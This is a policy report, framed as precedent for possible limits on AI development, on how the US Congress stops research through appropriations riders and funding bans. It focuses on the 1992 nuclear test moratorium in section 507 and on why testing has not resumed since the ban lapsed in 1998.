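# Research moratoria and funding bans passed by the US Congress as precedents for limits on AI

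## How can Congress stop research by withholding money?

Congress has several times halted research or weapons development by forbidding federal agencies to spend money on it. A spending bill stopped American nuclear testing in 1992. Since 1996, a provision in the annual health budget has kept federal money out of research that destroys human embryos. Other provisions have limited work on particular weapons, research on gun violence, government data mining and scientific cooperation with China. These measures are among the closest American precedents for a law that would slow or stop work on AI. A major difference is that private companies pay for most AI development.

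Many funding bans are riders, which are policy provisions attached to a spending bill. A rider often begins with the words "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to", followed by the activity Congress wants to stop. Some bans are moratoria, meaning halts that Congress intends to be temporary, even if they last longer than planned.

### Where the power comes from

The Constitution's Appropriations Clause allows no money to leave the Treasury "but in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". Congress is therefore the only branch that decides whether to fund a government programme and on what terms, according to *Regular Appropriations Acts* (Stiff, 2021), a guide from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's research arm.

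Congress usually controls research money through two kinds of law. An authorization act sets up a programme or writes its rules, and may name a sum that Congress expects to spend. The best-known example is the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). An appropriations act then lets the agency commit and pay out the money. *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2016), the standard manual from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes an authorization as a directive from Congress to itself, which Congress may later follow, exceed, cut or ignore. Congress can therefore stop a research programme that already has a statute, staff and a building, either by appropriating no money for it or by adding a sentence to the appropriation that excludes it.

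A funding ban in a spending act has the same force as any other statute, and it can override an older one. In *United States v. Dickerson* (1940), the Supreme Court enforced a spending provision that barred a payment required by existing law. But language in the committee reports that accompany spending bills does not legally bind an agency unless the act itself adopts it.

The Antideficiency Act makes officials personally responsible for obeying these limits. Congress passed the first version in 1870 and added criminal penalties in 1905. According to GAO's *Antideficiency Act* overview, federal employees may not commit or spend more than an appropriation makes available, or commit money before Congress has appropriated it. They also may not accept voluntary services for the government except in emergencies, which rules out one way of keeping an unfunded project going. Violators can be suspended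 without pay or dismissed, and in some cases fined up to $5,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both. The agency must also report the violation to the president and Congress.

The text of the Antideficiency Act limits how much an agency may spend, whereas a rider limits what it may spend money on. According to GAO's legal opinion *Antideficiency Act* (2009), if a statute forbids an agency to use any of its appropriations for some purpose, the agency has no money available for that purpose, so spending any amount on it violates the Act. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, agrees that the Act covers purposes but reads it more narrowly. In a 2007 opinion about whether the Environmental Protection Agency could buy refreshments for outside guests at its conferences, the office concluded that spending for a forbidden purpose violates the Act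 only when the prohibition is in the appropriation itself.

GAO objected that the Justice Department's reading puts form above substance. For years, each annual appropriations act barred the Pentagon from spending on publicity or propaganda. In October 2008, Congress made the bar permanent in an authorization act. Under the Justice Department's reading, the permanent bar would carry a weaker reporting duty than the temporary one. Anyone drafting a research ban therefore has a reason to put it in the spending bill, where the Act's penalties apply under either reading.

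### What one sentence reaches

Congress can withhold money from research with a sentence such as "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to conduct research on X." Drafters use separate phrases, which are easy to confuse, to set which money the ban covers and how long it lasts.

A ban on using money from "this Act" normally covers only one appropriations bill. Congress divides yearly spending among 12 regular bills, each for a fiscal year that starts in October and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. It often combines several of them into one omnibus law, but the opening sections of an omnibus normally define "this Act" in each division as that division alone. A research ban in the health division would then not apply to money for the Defense and Energy departments.

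When a funding ban covers money in "this or any other Act," it applies to every appropriations act for the same fiscal year, according to GAO, and the courts agree. The phrase widens the ban across the government but does not make it last longer.

A funding ban lasts beyond its fiscal year only if it includes wording that extends it, usually the word "hereafter". That word works best alongside wording that covers money from other acts, because next year's money will come from a different law. A reference to future fiscal years has the same effect as "hereafter". In the 2006 appropriation for the federal firearms bureau, Congress barred the use of money from "this or any other Act with respect to any fiscal year" to disclose gun-tracing data, with exceptions for law enforcement. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2007 that the phrase "with respect to any fiscal year" made the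 restriction permanent.

| Wording of the ban | Money it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| "None of the funds made available by this Act" | One bill, or one division of an omnibus | The fiscal year |
| "None of the funds made available by this or any other Act" | All appropriations for that year | The fiscal year |
| "Hereafter, none of the funds made available by this or any other Act" | All appropriations | Normally until Congress repeals it |
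| "None of the funds made available by this or any other Act with respect to any fiscal year" | All appropriations | Until Congress repeals it |

A yearly appropriations act covers a single fiscal year, so GAO and the courts presume that everything in it expires when that year ends, unless a provision's wording or nature makes clear that it lasts longer. The federal appeals court in Washington called this presumption "very strong" in 1992. In 2003, the appeals court in Boston held that Congress cannot overcome it by "sounding an uncertain trumpet". The provision in that case used the word "hereinafter", which the judges took to mean only "later in this document".

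The word "hereafter" does not always make a provision permanent. In *Auburn Housing Authority v. Martinez* (2002), the appeals court in New York refused to read a housing provision containing the word as permanent, because doing so would have repealed another section of the same law. When Congress re-enacts a provision every year, GAO takes this as a sign that Congress does not consider it permanent, though the repetition may be only a precaution if the text clearly says that the provision applies to future years. Congress can repeal even a permanent ban, since no Congress can bind the next.

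### Why riders pass

A rider is attached to a spending bill that Congress is under strong pressure to pass. Officials may not commit money that Congress has not appropriated, so much of the government has to stop work when a spending bill fails. A member who objects to a one-sentence rider must weigh that objection against the funding of whole departments.

A president who objects to a rider faces the same choice and must either veto the entire bill or sign it with the rider. Congress tried to let presidents cancel individual items through the Line Item Veto Act, but the Supreme Court struck down the law in June 1998 in *Clinton v. City of New York*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Line Item Veto Act Unconstitutional*, the Court found that the law had let the president alone amend or repeal parts of bills that both chambers had passed.

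Both chambers of Congress try to keep policy out of spending bills, and House Rule XXI bars general appropriations bills from including provisions that change existing law. But Congress need not fund everything it has authorized, so the House allows a provision that only declines to fund something, which it calls a "limitation". This is why riders are phrased negatively. *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* (Saturno, 2023) gives an example from the fortifications bill for fiscal 1910. The chair rejected an amendment requiring that all material bought under a provision of the bill be American-made, but allowed it after its sponsor reworded it to say that no money in the bill could be spent except on American goods.

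A limitation on spending can cover research as well as purchases. One amendment to a spending bill for fiscal 1974 would have barred the use of the bill's funds to further "in any way the research, development or construction" of a reusable space shuttle. The chair ruled the amendment in order, although the law had authorized the programme. The shuttle went ahead, so the example shows that the rules allow such a ban, but not what it would have achieved.

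The tests for a proper limitation make it easier to pass a rider that bans funding outright than one that draws fine distinctions. According to *House Practice*, the House's procedural manual, published by the U.S. Government Publishing Office, a limitation may cover only the money in the bill at hand and only for that bill's fiscal year, so riders that say "this or any other act" or "hereafter" are open to challenge. A limitation also may not give officials new duties or require them to make new findings. On that ground the chair ruled out a ban on abortion funding that made exceptions for danger to the mother's life, rape and incest, but upheld a flat ban that required officials only to interpret its words.

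A rider may depend on an outside event. The House once upheld a provision ending volunteer soldiers' pay a set time after the ratification of a peace treaty. Trigger clauses, which end or change a ban when a stated event happens, are similar.

In practice these rules affect how riders are worded more than whether they survive. They apply only when a member objects, and Saturno reports that for at least two decades most House spending bills have come to the floor under a special rule that waives nearly all such objections. In the Senate, a majority can vote that a policy amendment is germane to policy language the House has already put in the bill. Breaking these rules does not invalidate a provision once it becomes law.

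Continuing resolutions, the stopgap laws that fund agencies when the regular bills are late, help riders last. They usually cover only part of a year, though Congress has sometimes used them for a full year. The House does not count them as general appropriations bills, so Rule XXI does not apply to them. They commonly continue the previous year's funding under the previous year's conditions. Old riders therefore carry over without a separate vote, and anyone who wants to remove one has to persuade Congress to drop it.

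The Hyde Amendment, named after Representative Henry Hyde, shows how long a one-year provision can last if Congress keeps renewing it. It bars spending money from the yearly health, labour and education appropriations on most abortions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hyde Amendment* (2022), Congress first enacted it for fiscal 1977 and was still including it for fiscal 2022. The original excepted only abortions needed to save the woman's life. The 1979 version added exceptions for rape or incest, if promptly reported, and for severe, lasting damage to physical health. From 1981 to 1993 the life exception generally stood alone again, and since 1994 the provision has generally excepted rape and incest as well. Because the ban had to be renewed every year, each Congress could renegotiate it.

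### Funding bans and conduct bans

The Hyde Amendment is a funding ban, which bars the use of federal money for an activity but leaves the activity lawful for anyone who pays another way. Some states cover abortions for poor patients entirely from their own budgets. The Supreme Court upheld the amendment in *Harris v. McRae* (1980), reasoning that it "places no governmental obstacle in the path" of a woman who chooses an abortion. A conduct ban forbids the activity no matter who pays. State laws that prohibit abortion, which the Court allowed when it overruled *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022, are conduct bans.

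A funding ban can apply to only part of a federal programme. In January 2021 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Hyde Amendment covered the parts of federal student aid funded by the annual appropriations act, but not the parts funded by the Higher Education Act itself.

The effect of a funding ban also depends on who does the research. Salaries count as funds, and Congress has long known that it can restrict work by withholding pay. An amendment to a spending bill for fiscal 1943 would have denied pay to anyone who helped to print one volume of the Agriculture Department's yearbook. For scientists employed in a government laboratory, a ban on using funds therefore comes close to a ban on the work. A university researcher with a private grant, or a company spending its own revenue, can continue the same research.

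Congress can narrow that gap by placing conditions on the organization that receives the money, instead of only on how the money is spent. House precedents let a spending bill deny money to organizations that lack a given qualification, and the Solomon Amendment denies federal grants to universities that keep military recruiters off campus, even if the campus is paid for with other money. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 2006, but it has also limited such conditions. In 2012 it held that threatening states with the loss of all their Medicaid money unless they expanded the programme was coercive. In 2013 it struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal AIDS money to declare their opposition to prostitution, because the rule governed what they professed as well as how they used the grant. A condition on recipients works only on organizations that want federal money enough to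 comply.

The date on which a ban expires is a poor guide to its effect. A ban's legal life, the time for which it binds, can be longer or shorter than its practical life, the time for which the activity stays stopped. The ban that grew out of the 1992 testing moratorium has lapsed, yet the United States has not resumed nuclear explosions. The embryo-research provision has remained in force for three decades, but scientists with state or private money have continued the work that it keeps federal agencies from funding. This is an example of displacement, the movement of banned work to other funders, other places or secret budgets.

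## How did a spending bill end American nuclear testing?

The most recent American nuclear test took place under the Nevada desert on 23 September 1992. The next day, Congress passed a bill that funded dams, harbours and the Energy Department, the agency that builds the country's nuclear weapons. Section 507 of the bill halted testing for nine months, allowed up to 15 tests over the next three years or so, and banned testing from October 1996 unless another country tested. President Bill Clinton chose to extend the nine-month halt until the final ban took effect, so none of the 15 tests took place.

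### Why the Senate changed its position

The House of Representatives had tried to limit testing since the mid-1980s. In 1986 it voted to withhold money for one year from tests above one kiloton, the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT, if the Soviet Union accepted the same limit. House negotiators dropped the provision that October, just before President Ronald Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik. In return, Reagan promised to seek Senate approval of two older treaties that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. The House passed similar limits in 1987 and 1988 but lost them in negotiations with the Senate. Supporters of limits first won a Senate majority in August 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times report *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*.

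The end of the Cold War weakened the case for testing. In October 1991 Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to Soviet tests, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, kept to it after the Soviet Union broke up. France suspended its own tests in April 1992. In a speech that May (Congressional Record, 1992), Representative Les AuCoin of Oregon complained that Russia and France had stopped "but not George Bush's America". He urged Congress to pass a moratorium if the White House would not act.

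On 4 June 1992 the House voted 237 to 167 to add a one-year moratorium on nuclear testing to the annual defence authorization bill. The moratorium, proposed by Representative Mike Kopetski of Oregon, would have ended if the president certified that a former Soviet republic had conducted a nuclear test, according to *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium* (1992), part of the League of Conservation Voters' scorecard of votes in Congress. A week later, the House Appropriations Committee sent the full House an energy and water spending bill that also included a one-year moratorium.

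Senate supporters of limits on nuclear testing had a separate bill. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations held a hearing on it on 23 July, published as *Nuclear Testing Moratorium Act, S. 2064, and other nuclear testing issues* (1992). On 3 August the supporters took a faster route and attached their limits to the energy and water spending bill. The sponsors were Mark Hatfield of Oregon, the senior Republican on the Appropriations Committee; James Exon of Nebraska, who chaired the subcommittee on strategic forces; and George Mitchell of Maine, the Democratic majority leader. The amendment passed 68 to 26, with 17 Republicans in favour.

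The margin surprised observers, and the Los Angeles Times linked it to Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee. Nunn said he would vote for the limits despite misgivings and planned to use the defence bill to make changes. He seemed to want the final ban to start in 1997 or 1998. Mitchell argued that a halt would help Yeltsin against Russian officers who wanted to rebuild the nuclear arsenal.

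In September, negotiators from the two chambers replaced the Senate's provision with a softer compromise. In the debate of 17 September, Representative Jim Kolbe, an Arizona Republican, praised them for discarding a version he thought too restrictive, while Bernie Sanders, then a representative from Vermont, promised to support the stronger Senate language (Congressional Record, 1992). A week later the House adopted the Senate provision by 224 votes to 151. The Senate approved it by voice vote the same day, and President George H. W. Bush signed the bill on 2 October.

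### What section 507 allowed and forbade

Section 507 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 102-377* (1992) looks very different from the one-sentence limitations that House rules favour. It begins with "Hereafter" and allows money from "this Act or any other Act", for any fiscal year, to pay for a nuclear test only under the section's conditions. Two subsections also forbid the United States to conduct underground tests during stated periods, whatever money pays for them. The section therefore banned government conduct as well as funding, but the distinction made little practical difference because no private company or university was testing nuclear weapons.

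The halt ran from 1 October 1992 to 30 June 1993. After that, the president could resume testing only after sending Congress a report and waiting 90 days, not counting long recesses. Congress could block the plan during the wait by passing a joint resolution of disapproval. This was a weak check because the president could veto the resolution, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override.

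The reports were due by 1 March each year. Each had to include a schedule for resuming test talks with Russia and a plan for a worldwide test ban by 30 September 1996. The president also had to state how many warheads of each type the country would keep, describe their safety features, and say which warheads should get better ones. The report could list the tests required for those improvements only after providing this information.

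The law allowed at most five tests in the period that each report covered, and 15 in the four fiscal years that began in October 1992. The first report was to cover testing up to September 1994, and the next two a fiscal year each, so three reports could use up the whole allowance. Each test had to involve a weapon with at least one "modern safety feature", which the law defined as one of three things:

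- insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely to detonate in a fire or crash
- a fire-resistant pit, a plutonium core built to keep molten plutonium from escaping in a fire
- an enhanced detonation safety system, which keeps stray electricity from setting off the weapon

There were two exceptions. The president could order one test of another weapon's reliability in each report period, after certifying that it was vital to national security and giving Congress 60 days to object. The president could also let Britain conduct one test per period in Nevada, which counted towards the American maximum. The law has no such provision for counting reliability tests, although the League of Conservation Voters described the limit of 15 as covering both safety and reliability.

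These rules made it easy for a president to conduct no tests. The law required the government to compare costs and benefits before adding a safety feature to a warhead. A president who found no feature worth adding would have no safety tests to propose.

Weapons work that did not involve nuclear explosions continued. The negotiators' version of the bill gave the Energy Department's weapons programme about $4.57 billion, roughly 1 percent less than the year before, according to the Congressional Record. Sanders complained that almost $5 billion in the bill would go towards developing and producing new nuclear weapons.

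The final ban began after 30 September 1996 and would end at once if "a foreign state" tested after that date, with no vote in Congress or finding by the president. French and Chinese tests before the deadline did not count, but India's tests in May 1998 met the condition.

The House's June amendment would have lifted the ban if a former Soviet republic conducted a test, a narrower condition than the one in the enacted law. Accounts of the Senate version conflict. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban* (1992) gives the condition as a test by the Commonwealth of Independent States, the association of former Soviet republics. The Los Angeles Times reported at the time of the vote that a test by Russia "or any other country" would lift the ban. The newspaper's version is closer to the enacted text, so the condition had probably widened by the time the Senate voted in August.

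The wider trigger made the ban more fragile, since a test by a country with no role in the American-Russian rivalry could end it. Britain's government understood this within weeks. In October 1992, the defence minister Jonathan Aitken told Parliament that the position after 1996 would depend on whether any other country tested (Hansard, 1992).

### Why Bush signed a ban he opposed

The administration had opposed the moratorium from the start. In June the White House argued in its *Statement of Administration Policy* on the House bill that a halt would delay safety improvements and prevent the government from checking whether existing weapons still worked. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney called the Senate amendment "irresponsible". Officials said the country needed at least six tests a year, according to the Los Angeles Times report *House Joins Ban on Nuclear Tests; Collider Funds May Prevent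 Veto*. Section 507 allowed at most five in each report period.

Bush (1992), in his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993*, called section 507 "highly objectionable". He objected to its limits on the number and purpose of tests and to its trigger clause, which would make American testing depend on another country's actions instead of American security needs. He promised to seek a new law permitting "a modest number" of tests.

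The usual explanation for Bush's signature is the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas. Bush needed to win Texas in November, and the bill gave the project $517 million. *Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill*, in the Los Angeles Times, cites a senior Republican who said on the day of the final votes that the administration had abruptly dropped its opposition, partly because the collider made a veto politically untenable.

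Other evidence supports this account. Bush praised the collider in his signing statement before he criticised the test ban, and in remarks the same day he promised that the project would bring at least 7,000 jobs (Bush, 1992). A veto would have put the collider's funding at risk, because the House had voted 232 to 181 in June to end the project and only negotiations with the Senate had restored the money. Representative Jim Slattery, a Kansas Democrat who opposed the collider, complained that none of the negotiators had voted with the House majority.

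Bush signed the test ban even though he could probably have blocked it with a veto. The Senate's 68 votes in August were enough to override a veto, but the 224 votes in the House were 26 short of two-thirds of the members voting.

The evidence that Bush signed the bill to save the collider comes largely from one anonymous source, who said it was only part of the reason. The bill also paid for water projects across the country and for the weapons programme itself. Bush faced an election in a month, and on 17 September Congress still had to finish 12 of its 13 spending bills, with fewer than nine working days left by one Republican's estimate. He may also have thought the halt to testing would be temporary, since testing could resume in July 1993 and he intended to ask for a looser law. He already had several reasons to sign, and the collider probably decided the matter. Bush lost the election,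 and Congress cancelled the collider in October 1993, but the test ban remained.

### Why no one used the 15 tests

Clinton had campaigned for restricting tests and then ending them. On 3 July 1993, two days after the compulsory halt ended, he extended it at least through September 1994, as long as no other country tested. He said his administration had found the arsenal safe and reliable. He accepted that more tests might improve it further, but judged that they would encourage other countries to test and would undermine American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

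China tested a nuclear weapon that October. Clinton told the Energy Department to prepare for possible tests in 1994, subject to the reports and waiting periods in section 507, but he never ordered one. In March 1994 he extended the halt through September 1995. In January 1995 he extended it again, until a worldwide test ban treaty took effect, assuming that countries would sign one by 30 September 1996, the date section 507's own ban was due to begin.

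The rider made these extensions easy because a president who wanted no tests could let the deadlines pass instead of having to order a halt. A president who wanted tests had to submit a plan and defend it to Congress. Had Bush won re-election, his administration might have used the same law to conduct several tests a year. For more than three years, the length of the halt depended as much on who was president as on what Congress had enacted.

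The halt stopped British testing too, because Britain had no test site of its own and had tested only in Nevada since the early 1960s. In June 1992 Aitken told Parliament that Britain still needed a minimum programme of tests to keep its weapons effective and safe (Hansard, 1992). Section 507 allowed British tests until 1996 with the president's permission, but none took place.

### The case for more tests

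Supporters of further testing had two main arguments. The first was that some warheads lacked the newest features for preventing accidents, and designers wanted to test any weapon they altered to include them. The second was that the materials in a warhead change as it ages, and an explosion is the most direct proof that it still works. In a 1999 letter in the Congressional Record, six former defence secretaries, including Cheney, argued that confidence in the arsenal would inevitably decline over the decades under a permanent ban.

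Opponents of testing answered the safety argument with the accident record. The League of Conservation Voters pointed out that American weapons were already designed to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion, and that none had occurred in 45 years despite numerous accidents. A fire or crash could still scatter plutonium, but the League thought that spending billions of dollars on reducing exposure to lead or benzene would protect more people. This reply did not address whether old weapons would still work.

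The dispute over ageing led to a fight about very small tests. In August 1995 the Senate considered a defence bill that authorized hydronuclear experiments, which release only a tiny amount of nuclear energy. The Congressional Record of the debate shows that Exon, Hatfield and others proposed to strike the programme, but the Senate voted to keep its funding.

Supporters of the experiments cited a report by JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, but it gave them less support than they suggested. A September speech in the Congressional Record (1995) quoted the report's finding that very low-yield underground tests were "of limited value". JASON did see value in experiments with plutonium that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction.

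On 11 August 1995 Clinton announced that the United States would seek a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, however small. This "zero-yield" decision ruled out both hydronuclear tests and the larger ones that some Pentagon officials wanted the treaty to allow. To allow for ageing warheads, Clinton said he would be prepared, in consultation with Congress, to withdraw from the treaty and test if the government could no longer certify a weapon type essential to deterrence.

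Dissatisfied senators tried again in June 1996, when Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, and Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, proposed an amendment to loosen the coming ban. The White House replied in a letter, which Exon put into the Congressional Record, that the amendment was unnecessary and could delay or derail the treaty talks. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary said the moratorium had made a "significant contribution" to efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. The amendment did not become law. Clinton signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, six days before the last date on which section 507 permitted a test.

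## Why has the United States not tested since the legal ban lapsed?

The final ban in section 507 took effect on 1 October 1996 and ended 19 months later, on 11 May 1998, when India tested nuclear devices. Pakistan held its own tests later that month. Congress has not banned underground testing again, yet as of early December 2026 the United States had not set off a nuclear explosion since September 1992, a halt of 34 years.

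### How the ban ended itself

Section 507's trigger clause lifted the ban as soon as India tested, and it has no provision for restoring the ban if foreign testing stops. North Korea's six tests between 2006 and 2017 therefore made no difference to American law.

Congress never repealed the lapsed ban, but it has twice moved the text within the U.S. Code, the official collection of permanent federal laws arranged by subject.

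| Year | Where the clause stood | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Section 507(f) of the spending act, later a note in the Code's public health title | Enacted it |
| 2003 | 50 U.S.C. 2530 | Moved it without changing the words |
| 2013 | 50 U.S.C. 2530 | Rewrote the section, which now also covers atmospheric tests |
| 2025 | 10 U.S.C. 6121 | Moved the section to the title on the armed forces |

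Although the 2003 law cited the wrong public law number, the US Code's editors moved the clause "to reflect the probable intent of Congress". The latest move came on 18 December 2025, seven weeks after President Donald Trump called for new nuclear tests. Congress could have written a working ban then, but it kept the 1996 date, so the law still contains a prohibition that lapsed when India tested a nuclear weapon in 1998.

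The second half of the current section, printed in the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2025), still bars the use of money from the defence authorization act for fiscal 1994 "or any other Act for any fiscal year" to maintain the capability for atmospheric tests. The ban has no clause that lifts it if another country tests. Unlike the underground ban, it stops the government from preparing for a test as well as from holding one. Congress has faced little pressure to repeal it. A treaty has barred the United States from nuclear explosions in the atmosphere since 1963, and there is no serious lobby for resuming them.

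### How the laboratories manage without explosions

In 1993 Clinton ordered the Energy Department to find ways to maintain the arsenal without testing it. This led to the Stockpile Stewardship Program. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's nuclear weapons agency, now runs the program.

A full nuclear test shows all at once whether a weapon works, while stockpile stewardship checks this in parts. Technicians inspect stored weapons and test their components. The laboratories implode mock-ups and photograph them in mid-collapse, which Lewis and Stein (2025) describe in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an episode of their arms control podcast, as a kind of testing the country does all the time. Crews fly warheads without their nuclear explosives on real missiles and aircraft. Supercomputers then simulate the nuclear explosion.

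The nearest thing to a nuclear test is a subcritical experiment. Scientists in a tunnel in Nevada shock plutonium with chemical explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, so there is no nuclear explosion. They can see how the metal behaves under pressure and how ageing changes it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the United States had conducted 34 of these experiments by May 2024, and officials planned to reach three a year by the end of the decade.

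Since the defence authorization act for fiscal 2003, the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of the nuclear forces have had to assess the arsenal every year for the president and Congress. This gives anyone with serious doubts a formal way to raise them. In August 2024 the head of the NNSA said there were "no technical reasons" to test. Her agency runs the stewardship programme and has an interest in the programme's reputation, but it would also run any new tests.

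Much of the cost of ending nuclear tests has come from replacing them. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) puts the research and engineering part of the weapons programme at $3.31 billion for fiscal 2026, plus $368 million from a separate budget law. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $4.57 billion. Before adjusting for inflation, that is almost what the 1992 bill gave the entire programme.

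Stewardship gives the most confidence in designs that the country tested before 1992. The NNSA is carrying out seven warhead modernization programmes at once and plans to authorize new concepts, and some analysts fear that unfamiliar designs will lead to demands for explosive tests. Any renewed technical case for testing will probably start with such designs.

### The treaty the Senate rejected

Clinton sent the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty to the Senate in 1997. Ratification needs two-thirds of the senators voting, but on 13 October 1999 only 48 voted for the treaty and 51 voted against it.

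The treaty has never come into force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China, India and North Korea. Russia is also among the nine because it withdrew its ratification in November 2023.

The American signature on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still carries some legal weight. *Trump's Nuclear Test Rhetoric and Reality* (Kimball, 2025) argues that an explosive test would violate the country's legal obligation as a signatory. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns against testing. A country that has signed a treaty usually must not defeat its purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. A president could therefore end the obligation with an announcement, and an American court would be unlikely to enforce it in the meantime.

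The treaty's main effect has been political. Its 188 signatories and working network of monitoring stations make an explosion of any size hard to hide and embarrassing for the country responsible. But the United States did not resume testing after the Senate voted against ratification, which is good evidence that the treaty alone does not sustain the halt.

### Why testing might help rivals more

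The United States conducted far more nuclear tests than any other country before it stopped. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, counts 1,030 tests by the United States, 715 by Russia and 45 by China. The US government's figure of 1,054 includes 24 joint tests with Britain. The simulations rely on data from past tests, and China, with only 45, has much less to work from.

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argued in November 2025 that a return to testing would let Russia and China resume their own tests and catch up. President Vladimir Putin had said the month before that Russia would respond in kind if others tested. On Hecker's view, the halt preserves an American advantage, so even a president who did not care about treaties would have reason to keep it.

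Some former Trump administration officials disagree. One argued in 2024 that the country should test new weapons to stay ahead of the Russian and Chinese arsenals combined. The disagreement depends on how much the simulations can be trusted for new designs and whether rivals are already testing in secret. If they are, the halt protects less of the American lead than Hecker supposes. Even so, a National Research Council report that Hoover cites found that very small tests could be of some benefit to China but "of limited value" to the American stockpile, given the tools of the stewardship programme.

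### Time, money and Nevada

A president who ordered an explosive test would have to wait for it. Since 1993 the government has aimed to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a decision. A 2012 study by the National Academies of Sciences found that environmental, health and safety rules account for more of the delay than equipment does. The president can waive those rules by declaring a national emergency, which could shorten the wait.

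How soon the United States could test depends on the test's purpose. One source told CNN that the first scientifically useful data would take at least 36 months, and longer if opponents sued. The source said officials who wanted only to "make the ground shake" could do it sooner, but the test would serve only as a political signal.

The Congressional Research Service gives no figure for the cost of testing, which would depend on the test, and the NNSA has not funded test readiness as a separate programme since fiscal 2010. But three years of preparation would probably span three annual budgets, and Congress could add a rider to any of them.

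A new test would almost certainly take place in Nevada, which Moniz, energy secretary under President Barack Obama, calls the only site now suitable. The government held 928 tests there, 100 of them in the open air. Since 1990 a federal programme has compensated some of the people whose health the testing may have harmed. In May 2025 Nevada's legislature voted unanimously to support the moratorium. Kimball also cites a 2024 University of Maryland survey in which 75 percent of Americans supported the worldwide halt.

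Nevada also benefits from non-explosive testing. In April 2026 Representative Susie Lee, a Nevada Democrat, pressed the energy secretary for steady funding of the new underground laboratories at the Nevada National Security Site, according to ExchangeMonitor's *EnergySec stresses importance of NNSS and non-explosive tests* (2026). So the state's politicians can oppose explosive tests and still defend the site's budget.

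### Which restraints matter most

Stewardship and the American lead in data probably explain most of the halt. Because of them, American scientists would learn little from a test, while other countries would benefit a good deal. They also fit the record better than the treaty does, because presidents who opposed ratification kept the moratorium too, including Trump, whose 2018 nuclear policy review reaffirmed it.

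Lead time and Nevada's opposition are weaker restraints. Any president could start preparing in the first year of a term and test before the end of it, and a single state cannot veto a federal programme. They do work well against a passing impulse. In May 2020 newspapers reported that Trump officials had discussed a test, which some advocates thought would help in arms talks with Russia and China. A test would have taken two to three years to prepare, so officials could not have carried one out quickly to gain leverage in the talks.

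Section 507 also contributed. From 1992 to 1998 it made testing either illegal or laborious, and during that time the laboratories began building a substitute. By the time the ban lapsed, the government could assess its weapons without testing them.

### Trump's order to test

The greatest challenge to the halt came on the night of 29 October 2025, when Trump announced on social media that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". He said the process would begin immediately.

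It was unclear what Trump had ordered. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, tests missiles, while the Energy Department is responsible for nuclear explosions. Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion. Moniz thought Trump probably had delivery systems like these in mind.

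Trump told reporters the next day that it was appropriate to test "with others doing testing", according to Michigan Public's *Trump says he wants to resume nuclear testing* (2025). His subordinates did not settle whether he meant explosive tests. Vice President JD Vance said the arsenal worked but "you got to keep on top of it". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of "resuming testing" and promised to move quickly. The admiral nominated to command the nuclear forces told senators he would not presume that Trump meant explosions, the trade publication ExchangeMonitor reported.

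On 2 November, Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department would have to carry out any test, said the plans were for "system tests" with no nuclear explosion, as Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press. Kimball noted a month later that the White House had not confirmed this.

The budget is consistent with Wright's account. The administration's request for fiscal 2027 contains no line for explosive testing, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026), although it includes more money for flight tests. The missing line is only moderate evidence, because the NNSA has long spread its readiness work across other accounts.

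### Accusations against Russia and China

The phrase "on an equal basis" would mean something different if other countries were secretly setting off small nuclear explosions. The United States has accused Russia of this since 2019. In February 2026 it also accused China of conducting a very low-yield test at Lop Nur, China's old test site, in June 2020.

The US government treats it as established that China has tested. On 30 September 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that it had set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of "decoupled" tests, the kind it says China conducted. In a decoupled test, the device explodes inside a large chamber instead of in tightly packed rock, which greatly reduces the shock that reaches distant seismometers.

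No one outside the government has confirmed the accusation. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the text of a talk Kimball gave in October, describes the data from the treaty's monitoring stations and other civilian networks as inconclusive. The treaty would allow short-notice inspections that might settle such a case, but it is not in force, partly because the United States has refused to ratify it.

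Whether the accusation is true does not affect the legality of American testing, because India's tests had lifted the ban long before 2020. The accusation matters as a political argument for testing, and it would matter in law if Congress passed a new ban with a new condition for lifting it.

### Bills to restore the ban

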